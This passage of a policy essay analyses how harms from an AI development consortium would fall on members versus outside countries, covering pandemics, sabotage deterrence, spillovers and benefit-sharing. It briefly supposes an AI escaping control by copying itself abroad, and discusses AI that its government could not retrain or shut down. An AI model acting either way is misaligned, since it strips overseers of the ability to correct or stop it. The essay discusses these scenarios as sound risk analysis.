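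A smaller failure might hit members first, because the consortium's models would run in members' data centres, and their companies and armed forces would probably have the most access to them. If people stopped the failure early, the damage might never leave the consortium, and the ratio of harm outside it to harm inside would be close to zero. If the AI had already copied itself abroad, it might survive longest in countries with few people able to find and remove it, and the ratio could rise above 1. This is guesswork, since nobody has seen a loss of control on a national scale.

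The danger also grows with the system's power. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a system strong enough to give its owner military dominance would, if uncontrolled, threaten its owner's survival too. Gaining such dominance would probably require fast progress, which leaves little time to develop new control methods, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones.

Even so, members and non-members could disagree about how much risk to take, because they would share the harm equally but not the benefits. Suppose that a total loss of control would cost each person 100 points of well-being. Success would be worth 25 points to each member and 5 to each non-member. People who consider only their own interests would go ahead if the probability of losing control is below

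benefit / (benefit + loss)

Members would accept a risk of up to 20%, while non-members would accept less than 5%. At a risk of 10%, members would proceed even though a disaster would kill them along with everyone else.

A rival makes members accept still more risk. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. A consortium that had stopped outside development would no longer face the 20% risk, so it could wait. For outsiders, this may be the best argument for a consortium.

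The riskiest step would probably be letting AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect a state that does this to alarm even its allies, who would be in the same danger. Allies inside a consortium would at least have votes and perhaps the kill switch that Forethought describes, while states outside it would have neither.

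### Pandemics and unequal protection

AI could help a small group create and release a dangerous disease. If the disease spread easily, it would cross the consortium's borders, but vaccines and hospital care would not reach everyone at the same time. COVID-19 is the best recent example of how unequal the effects can be.

Official death counts are unreliable for this comparison because many poor countries tested few people. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from earlier years. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts the total for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, 2.74 times the reported number. The table combines the shares in PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* with figures for older people from *COVID-19 Mortality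 and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults* (Wong, Brooks and colleagues, 2023).

| Countries by income | Share of all excess deaths | Excess deaths per 100,000 people aged 60 or over, per year | Older people with a full first course of vaccine by the end of 2022 (median country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 308 | 90% |
| Upper-middle | 28% | 423 | 70% |
| Lower-middle | 53% | 1,039 | 73% |
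| Low | 4% | 752 | 33% |

If high-income countries had been the consortium, 85% of COVID-19 deaths would have fallen outside it. But about 84% of the world's people also lived outside, so the burden ratio was only about 1.1. Among people aged 60 or over, the ratio was about 2.2, and an older person in a lower-middle-income country was more than three times as likely to die as one in a high-income country. The overall ratio was lower because COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and poorer countries have proportionally fewer of them. By Wong and colleagues' figures, roughly a quarter of people in high-income countries were over 60, against about 9% in lower-middle-income ones.

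*Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pools results from 79 countries, finds a wider gap for people of all ages, with 76 excess deaths per 100,000 in high-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income countries and 150 in upper-middle-income countries. But such a pooled average can give Bolivia nearly as much weight as India, despite India's much larger population.

Some rich countries did badly in the COVID-19 pandemic. Common Dreams (2022) reports WHO estimates of 140 excess deaths a year per 100,000 people in the United States and 96 worldwide, so the rate in the rest of the world was about 0.7 times the US rate. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* puts the rate at 90 in its high-income region and 24 in East Asia, South-East Asia and Oceania. Those figures end in 2021, a year before China lifted its strict controls. Deaths in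 Japan and New Zealand were below the expected level, so the disease would have affected members of Forethought's consortium very differently.

The figures for poor countries are also uncertain. Only six of the 47 countries in the WHO's Africa region had nationwide monthly death records, so Msemburi and colleagues used a statistical model to predict deaths in most of the others. India accounts for almost a third of the world total, and its estimate ranges from 3.3 to 6.5 million deaths.

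Vaccine timing probably explains part of the gap. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, but supply didn't meet the world's needs until late 2021. About 70% of the excess deaths came in 2021, when a vaccine existed but most people in poorer countries couldn't yet get one. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries and found that the gap between advanced and emerging economies was largest in 2021, with no consistent gap from 2022.

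This pattern doesn't prove that vaccines made the difference. Wong and colleagues did not test the link, and low-income countries had the fewest vaccinated people but a small share of the deaths. Healthcare mattered too. Jang and colleagues found that deaths not officially attributed to COVID-19 in emerging economies were about 10% above normal in 2020 and 2021. They blame disrupted healthcare and wider strain, but uncounted COVID-19 deaths would look the same in the data, and their sample includes few poor countries.

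An engineered disease might have more unequal effects than COVID-19 did. If it killed young adults as readily as old people, poorer countries would lose the advantage of their young populations, and the ratio might be closer to 2.2 than to 1.1. The ratio would move back towards 1 if the disease overwhelmed every hospital before anyone had a vaccine.

AI could also widen the gap by speeding up members' protection. Suppose a disease kills the same fraction of unprotected people each month everywhere, and vaccination stops the deaths. The burden ratio is then

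months until non-members have the vaccine / months until members have it

If members wait 8 months for a vaccine and non-members wait 16, non-members wait twice as long. If the consortium's AI cuts both waits by 6 months, fewer people die in both groups, but non-members then wait five times as long as members. Members would also lose only a quarter as many people as before, so they would have less reason to prevent the outbreak. They could avoid widening the gap by immediately sharing the vaccine design, which costs almost nothing to copy, and paying for factories outside the consortium, which take time to build.

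### Sabotage and war between major powers

States that expect permanent subordination might attack the consortium before it could complete its most powerful AI. *The Manhattan Trap* makes this argument about an American project. It assumes that superintelligence would neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons and that those countries know it. China or Russia would then see the project as a threat to their survival. A full nuclear attack would be suicidal, but their leaders might hope that a cyberattack or a missile strike on data centres would stay limited. They would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards they could no longer deter anyone.

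Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem. If rivals can spy on the project, they can steal enough to keep up, but shutting them out gives them more reason to attack. Moving everything to a few guarded sites makes theft harder but lets one strike destroy more. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about such a race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes this sudden shift in power in order to criticise people who want to race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If so, no single moment would justify a war. Burdette and Demelash (2025) argue in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the probability of a preventive war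 is low in absolute terms.

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that states are more likely to start such a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The consortium itself might therefore attack an outside country that was about to break its ban on frontier training. If the target were China, members would suffer heavily. A country without nuclear weapons or strong allies could do much less damage in return, so the burden ratio could be very high.

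In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage is meant to create stability. They expect each major power to threaten to disable any rival project that comes close to dominance, starting with spying and covert sabotage and using physical attacks on data centres as a last step. Knowing this, no state would dare to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a description of how states may soon behave and denies that it calls for attacks.

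States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These are imperfect precedents for an attack on the United States, because Iran and North Korea were attacked by much stronger states, and the Allies were already at war with Germany.

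Critics doubt that the threats would work. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains that governments counting a rival's chips could mistake a new cloud service for a race to superintelligence, or miss a better algorithm that needs few chips. Since waiting could be fatal, each side would be tempted to strike on weak evidence. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better security could make covert sabotage impossible and leave only the threat of missiles.

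Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race, so abandoning MAIM wouldn't remove them. They would treat fully automated AI research as the line no state may cross. They write that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also note that vague threats can deter, as American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons seem to have done. But vague threats work best when states can see what their rivals are doing, and AI Frontiers objects that they often can't.

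Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates about a 25% chance that this kind of deterrence will delay American AI by at least six months. This is the product of three probabilities: a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that it will then sabotage American AI, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. These figures are personal judgements, and they depend on one another, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back.

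Burden ratios for such conflicts would often be below 1, because the attacker would aim at members. Suppose China destroyed data centres worth $1 trillion and suffered $1 trillion of damage in return, while the rest of the world lost $100 billion in trade. The nine founders would lose about $1,300 a person, China about $700 and everyone else about $16. A nuclear war would be far worse for all three groups, and bystanders could starve if smoke from burning cities ruined harvests.

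Members would therefore have a strong reason to reassure China and Russia. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why a promise not to threaten another country's survival is hard to believe. A penalty that would deter a state today may look trivial once AI has made that state far richer and stronger. Its leaders or their aims may also change. Reassurance could still work, because rivals would be unsure whether AI could give anyone such power, and a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent an attack.

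The more a state would gain from racing alone, the more it needs to trust its rival before holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* models the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In its illustration, each side gets 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 9 points, that chance would have to be more than 50%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

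None of this gives members a reason to reassure Kenya, which couldn't attack their data centres. Members could even secure peace with China in a way that harms other countries, for example by agreeing that neither side would sell its best models to anyone else.

### How exported harms come back

Harms that begin outside the consortium can also spread to its members. In the earlier example of harm B, members would change their minds if each dollar lost outside also cost them a little over six cents. If their losses came ten years later and they discounted the future at 5% a year, that figure would rise to about ten cents. Elected leaders might ignore even a loss of that size, since most would have left office by then.

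**Disrupted trade and suppliers.** People who lose income buy less from abroad. If outsiders cut their purchases from members by ten cents for each dollar they lost, and a fifth of those sales had been profit, members would lose two cents per dollar. Members would feel that loss quickly, but it would be too small to make them stop harm B. Losing a supplier can cost much more. In August 2021 Toyota announced that it would cut its worldwide production for September by 40%, partly because COVID-19 outbreaks had closed factories in South-East Asia. Members would have a reason to protect countries that make parts they can't replace within weeks. Those countries include Malaysia and Vietnam, but hardly Malawi or Honduras.

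**Migration.** More than a million people applied for asylum in the EU in 2015, and the political effects were fast and large. Most of the applicants were fleeing war. Job losses from AI would probably push people out more slowly, and the poorest often can't afford to leave. Migration would also affect members unevenly, since Germany and the United States are easier to reach over land than Japan or New Zealand. Members could try to limit arrivals without addressing the cause. In 2016 the EU promised up to €6 billion to support refugees in Turkey, which agreed to take back people who crossed to Greece. Members might even gain from migration if they admitted only the workers they wanted, such as nurses and engineers.

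**Debt crises.** A country that earns less from exports may be unable to repay its dollar loans. When Mexico ran out of dollars in August 1982, the largest American banks had lent Latin America more than their entire capital. The United States arranged emergency money within days. The rescue protected the banks much better than the borrowers, and Latin American income per person was lower in 1990 than in 1980. A default by India or Brazil could still harm members' banks. Sri Lanka's default in 2022 did those banks little harm, so members would have little financial reason to prevent another like it.

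Attacks that reach members through poorly defended networks outside the consortium could come within hours and be very expensive, so they are the harm most likely to change a decision about releasing a model. But members could respond more cheaply than by delaying release, by requiring foreign suppliers to meet security standards and disconnecting those that fail. A small firm in Nairobi that had lost its data in an attack might then lose its customers too. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* argues that everyone invests too little in preparing for failures of AI safety, because preparation benefits many parties while the costs fall on a few. Each member could likewise leave it to the others to pay for better defences in Africa.

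**Loss of cooperation on safety.** Countries that feel cheated might stop reporting accidents, refuse inspections or let someone train a forbidden model on their territory. Indonesia used this kind of leverage in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011, governments agreed on a system that gives countries some benefits in return for samples. The case shows that a country without chips or nuclear weapons can sometimes change the rules, though in this case it took four years.

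The harm to members could be enormous if one uninspected AI project outside the consortium led to a loss of control. But that harm is uncertain, and few outsiders have enough computing power to make the threat serious. A consortium might prefer cutting off an uncooperative country's chip supply to making concessions to it.

### When members' caution protects other people

Shared harms would make members more careful, but their precautions would help non-members only if they also reduced exported harms. Some precautions would, while others would do nothing for non-members or leave them worse off.

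| Precaution | Effect on shared harms | Effect on exported harms |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for longer before release | Lowers the risk of losing control | Gives workers and poorly staffed agencies more time to prepare |
| Protecting models from theft | Makes misuse less likely | Slows criminals, but makes outsiders more dependent on the consortium |
| Refusing access to countries that might misuse AI | Makes misuse less likely | Increases the harm from exclusion |
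| Making AI obey its operators reliably | Lowers the risk of losing control | Gives members a more dependable tool for coercion |
| Strengthening members' own hospitals and networks | Reduces members' losses | Does little for outsiders and weakens members' reason to prevent the harm |

Strengthening only members' defences could shift a shared harm onto states outside the consortium. Mazarr proposes a US strategy centred on resilience, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and disaster recovery plans. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the systems that support AI more resilient. Such measures could reduce the temptation to attack and would be sensible for any country. But if a consortium adopted them only in member states, its members could survive an accident that still ruined people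 elsewhere, and they might then take more risks.

A rule requiring AI to respect sovereignty could do more for outsiders. Patell and Guest list ways to reassure rivals, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern American AI. Delaney describes a version in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build an AI without the same rule. If the rule covered every country, members that adopted it because they feared a Chinese attack would also help protect Kenya from a coup. Kenya would gain nothing if members agreed the rule only with states that could attack them. Even a universal rule would leave the consortium free to raise its prices or stop selling.

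## How far promised payments and access would offset the harms

Outsiders bear less of a harm if members pay for it. In the earlier example of harm B, members gained $0.5 trillion from a decision that cost outsiders $7.4 trillion. If a treaty made members pay for that damage, they would lose money on the decision and drop it. A payment that doesn't depend on the damage lacks this effect. If outsiders received a tenth of the consortium's profits, they would be somewhat better off, but members would still keep nine tenths of whatever a reckless release earned, however much damage it did. The main proposals all offer payments or access of this second kind, so they could offset part of a harm but would do little to prevent it.

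### What the proposals offer

Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the means of developing AI (such as chips and training), access to finished systems, and money. Forethought's plan offers mainly access and money. A non-member in good standing could buy access to models the project opened to customers and trade in products developed with AI. Members would promise it a fair share of "newly-valuable resources" and promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries in good standing would also share 10% of the project's equity, half divided equally between countries and half by population. Non-members not in good standing would get none of this.

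Forethought considers it fair to share payments and access with outside countries, but its main reason for doing so is that countries that gain from the project have less reason to steal its models or race against it. Forethought's summary describes the access as cheap, but the draft treaty only lets these countries buy it and sets no limit on what the project may charge.

Hausenloy and colleagues would share benefits only among signatories. They expect the first benefits to be scientific discoveries, such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share. They expect profits from more general AI to come later, and they call for a mechanism to distribute those profits equitably but don't design one.

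Korinek and Stiglitz wrote about today's technology companies and propose changing the rules for everyone:

- **Tax.** Multinational companies can report their profits in countries with low taxes. Governments could instead divide a company's worldwide profit by a formula. If Brazil accounted for 5% of an AI supplier's sales and the formula used only sales, Brazil could tax 5% of the profit. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a formula based only on sales may disadvantage developing countries.
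- **Competition.** Developing countries could set up a joint competition authority to police technology giants. The giants' home governments have little reason to do it for them, because they share in the profits.
- **Intellectual property.** Patents could expire sooner in poor countries. Inventors would lose little, because they earn most of their money in rich ones. This could make an AI-designed drug cheaper in Malawi, but it wouldn't open up the AI model itself, which its owner can simply keep secret.

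A consortium would make the first two changes harder to achieve, because the governments that would have to agree to them would own the supplier and a treaty would protect the supplier's monopoly.

### Which harms each offer would reduce

| Offer | What it could offset | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits | Income that moves abroad | Lost entry-level jobs |
| Guaranteed access to models | Withholding of models | High prices and a shortage of chips |
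| Promise to respect sovereignty | Threats of attack | Tariffs and threats to withdraw benefits |
| Taxing profits where customers live | Income that moves abroad | Countries that buy little AI |
| Joint competition authority | Overcharging | Refusal to sell |
| Shorter patents | High prices for new drugs and products | Secret models |

Money is a poor replacement for a first job that leads to better work. Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times that the Philippine industry's challenge is to create more entry-level openings. If companies stop hiring, it is hard to compensate the people who lose out, because nobody knows who would have got the jobs. A government could use its share of the profits to create other work. Korinek and Stiglitz favour spending on infrastructure, health and care for the elderly, which employs people with little training and provides something useful. This would help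 many workers, but it wouldn't bring in the foreign currency that call centres earn.

The Philippine government might also spend the money badly. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* raises the concern that automated mines would make coups more attractive, because whoever ran the recognised government would collect the income without needing workers. Profits paid to governments could also encourage coups.

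Guaranteed access would help most against a cut-off, but customers would use the models on the project's computers, so the project could still end that access. Chips in the buyer's country would offer more protection. Clare and colleagues point out that sharing such resources makes countries more independent but also spreads technology that can be misused. They see fewer drawbacks in sharing defensive tools, such as AI that improves cybersecurity or detects outbreaks. Those tools could reduce the harm from cyberattacks in countries with enough staff to use them.

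Neither money nor access would stop coercion. A guaranteed income would help a country withstand a tariff, but the country still could not defend itself against an army of autonomous weapons. Forethought's promise on sovereignty addresses that danger directly, but it depends on members' willingness to keep it.

### How much money would be needed

Development aid is the closest thing to a standing system of payments from rich countries to poor ones, and it is smaller than the combined service exports of India and the Philippines. The OECD (2026) puts official aid at $174.3 billion in 2025. The Reserve Bank of India puts India's exports of software and outsourced services at $204.7 billion in the year to March 2025. IBPAP's *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* puts the industry's revenue at $40.3 billion for 2025. The broader Indian figure in the table, reported by Outlook Business, covers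 all services, including many that AI threatens less.

| | Billions of dollars a year | Compared with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Official development aid | 174.3 | 1.0 |
| Indian software and outsourcing, plus Philippine outsourcing | 245.0 | 1.4 |
| All Indian services, plus Philippine outsourcing | 461.6 | 2.6 |

This income is unlikely to disappear entirely, and some of the revenue pays for imports. But replacing even a tenth of the narrower total would take $24.5 billion a year, or 14% of all aid. At least 72% of India's software exports go to the five English-speaking countries among the founding members in Forethought's proposal, so the countries that saved money by automating the work would largely be the ones asked to pay.

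Forethought's proposed equity could provide much more than aid does, but only if the project became extremely profitable. If it paid out $1 trillion a year, far more than any company earns today, and 185 non-members were in good standing, they would share $100 billion a year. Each country would receive about $270 million, plus about $6.60 for each of its people.

| | Payment per year | Per person |
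|---|---|---|
| India | $10 billion | $7 |
| Philippines | $1.05 billion | $9 |
| Jamaica | $0.29 billion | $100 |
| Tuvalu | $0.27 billion | $27,000 |

The promised payments would cover about half of India's loss if its software exports fell by a tenth, and about a quarter of a similar loss in the Philippines. The Philippine payment would cover the wages of about 80,000 outsourcing agents at $1,100 a month each, or 4% of the industry's workers. The formula bases payments on population and statehood without regard to harm, so Tuvalu, which has around 10,000 people and almost no outsourcing industry, would become rich.

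The money might also come too late. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and wants the project to fund runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. With costs that high, the project could pay its shareholders nothing for years while its models were replacing workers.

### Why good standing is a lever

The benefits need some conditions, since a country could otherwise take the money and still build a rival model. Inspectors could check compliance with the training limit fairly objectively. The draft treaty's ban on cyberattacks "or other aggressive action" against members is much vaguer, and members might try to apply it to a country that seized a data centre or stopped exporting a mineral.

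More generous benefits make outside countries richer, but they also give members more bargaining power, because members can threaten to exclude countries that don't comply. Suppose a country receives $10 billion a year in profits and gains another $30 billion a year from using the project's models. Exclusion would cost it $40 billion a year. If it sees a 50% chance that members would carry out the threat, it would be better off accepting any demand that costs less than $20 billion a year. If the benefits doubled, that limit would rise to $40 billion.

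Clare and colleagues similarly argue that benefit sharing in general can create dependence that leading states use to influence recipients, and that some leading states may see this as an advantage. They also describe proposals to make access conditional on adopting common safety rules. Under Belfield's proposal, for example, states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. A specialist agency might apply the rules more evenly than members would by voting, provided members didn't control it.

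In Forethought's draft treaty, the founders could together outvote everyone else, so they could exclude a country or amend the treaty to reduce the 10% share. Outsiders would be safer if the conditions covered only training and cyberattacks, an independent court judged violations, and a country kept the shares it had already received. The draft provides none of these protections.

### Why outsiders might not believe the promises

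Consortium members would promise payments and access while they still needed other countries to refrain from training models, keep their markets open and supply materials. Members would have to keep those promises after the consortium had pulled far ahead, when other countries' cooperation might be worth much less to them.

Suppose members pay outsiders $100 billion a year for cooperation that is worth $300 billion a year to the members. Ten years later, the consortium is so far ahead that nobody could catch up, and the same cooperation is worth $40 billion a year. Members that considered only their own interests would then stop paying and be $60 billion a year better off. Outsiders could respond by training their own models again, but by then they would have lost ten years of experience and would probably lack the chips. A government that foresees this has reason to demand more at the start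 or to refuse the deal.

Hausenloy and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they call for "early credible commitments" that all nations can take part, but they don't explain what would make a commitment credible.

Recent aid cuts show how quickly rich countries can withdraw money. Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and American aid fell by 56.9%. The total fell by about $41 billion before adjusting for inflation, roughly the annual revenue of the Philippine outsourcing industry. The cuts were larger than the OECD had projected a year earlier (OECD, 2026). Only four of the 34 main donors gave more than the UN target of 0.7% of national income.

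Aid is an imperfect comparison, because most of it is voluntary and the United States broke no treaty by cutting it. Shareholders have stronger legal claims than aid recipients, but a non-member that held shares would probably have to enforce its claims in a member country's courts.

### Ways to make members keep their word

Most of the proposed remedies give other countries something before the consortium becomes dominant. Several come from Forethought's essay on middle powers, which is about richer democracies such as Britain and Japan. Those remedies would be much harder for Kenya or Bangladesh to use.

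Forethought suggests that middle powers make early investments of billions or even trillions of dollars in leading AI companies in return for guaranteed access. Owning shares gives some protection, because a government that seized them from foreigners would frighten other investors. But the government could take much of the money without seizing the shares, for example through a special tax on foreign shareholders. A consortium could also license its models cheaply to members' own companies. The profits would then appear in those companies' accounts, so a 10% share of the consortium's own profit would be worth little. Poor countries also can't afford many shares.

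A country could host a secure data centre in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. AI companies might welcome this because it would strengthen their position against the American government. If the supplier broke the agreement, the host could seize the building and its chips. But the owner could encrypt the models or disable them remotely, so the host might be unable to use them, and it wouldn't receive newer ones. Forethought's proposed international project would put all of its data centres in founding states, so non-members would have none to seize.

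Kill switches would let allies shut down the data centres if the United States withdrew their access once it had superintelligence. Forethought thinks governments would demand these switches only late, after they had understood what AGI meant for their security. American forces might disable the switches, and a shutdown is too drastic a penalty for most broken promises. Germany might shut down the data centres to prevent a takeover, but it would be very unlikely to do so because the consortium had stopped paying Malawi, which would have no switch of its own.

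AI built to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to attack them would protect those countries only if the United States couldn't retrain it, turn it off, replace it with another AI or destroy its data centres. Forethought concedes that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which might seem insane to the United States. The protection would also be very hard to verify. Even after checking how developers trained the AI, inspectors would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower it, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

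In a less extreme version, other countries would ask now to see the rules that govern AI used by the American government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Forethought advises them to start early because their leverage will shrink. It also suggests training superintelligence to guarantee other countries equal access to frontier AI.

Benefits that members can't take back, such as a published vaccine design, are easier to trust. Korinek and Stiglitz consider public ownership of new knowledge the most efficient way to spread it, with governments or charities paying for the research. The consortium could also make its older models public by releasing their weights. This would work badly for its most powerful models, because criminals could download them too.

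### Why compensation might be cheap

The best reason to expect members to keep paying is that they might hardly notice the cost. Donor countries have a combined national income of about $67 trillion. If AI made them ten times richer and they gave 1% of their income, they would pay $6.7 trillion a year, almost 40 times today's aid. That would be about $890 for each person outside Forethought's nine founding states, more than the average income in Malawi today. The donors would still be 9.9 times as rich as they are now. If they gave only 0.26% of their income, as they did in 2025, that would still be about $230 a person.

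Forethought makes a similar argument about sovereignty. It argues that the United States would give up little by promising not to attack other countries, because it could still protect itself and become as rich as it liked. In return, other countries would trade with it and leave its data centres alone. Their citizens could become very rich by today's standards even as those countries' share of the world economy shrank.

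Korinek and Stiglitz add that rich countries have a selfish reason to share, since poor countries might otherwise turn against globalisation. That reason would weaken if consortium members no longer needed much from poor countries.

The Argument is more doubtful about payments, because large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones have little precedent and voters have never much liked paying benefits to foreigners. It also suggests that poor countries might do well without payments if cheap AI improved their schools, hospitals and local businesses. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that prices for advanced models are falling fast. Both trends depend on developers competing for users, and a consortium with a monopoly on frontier training would largely end that competition.
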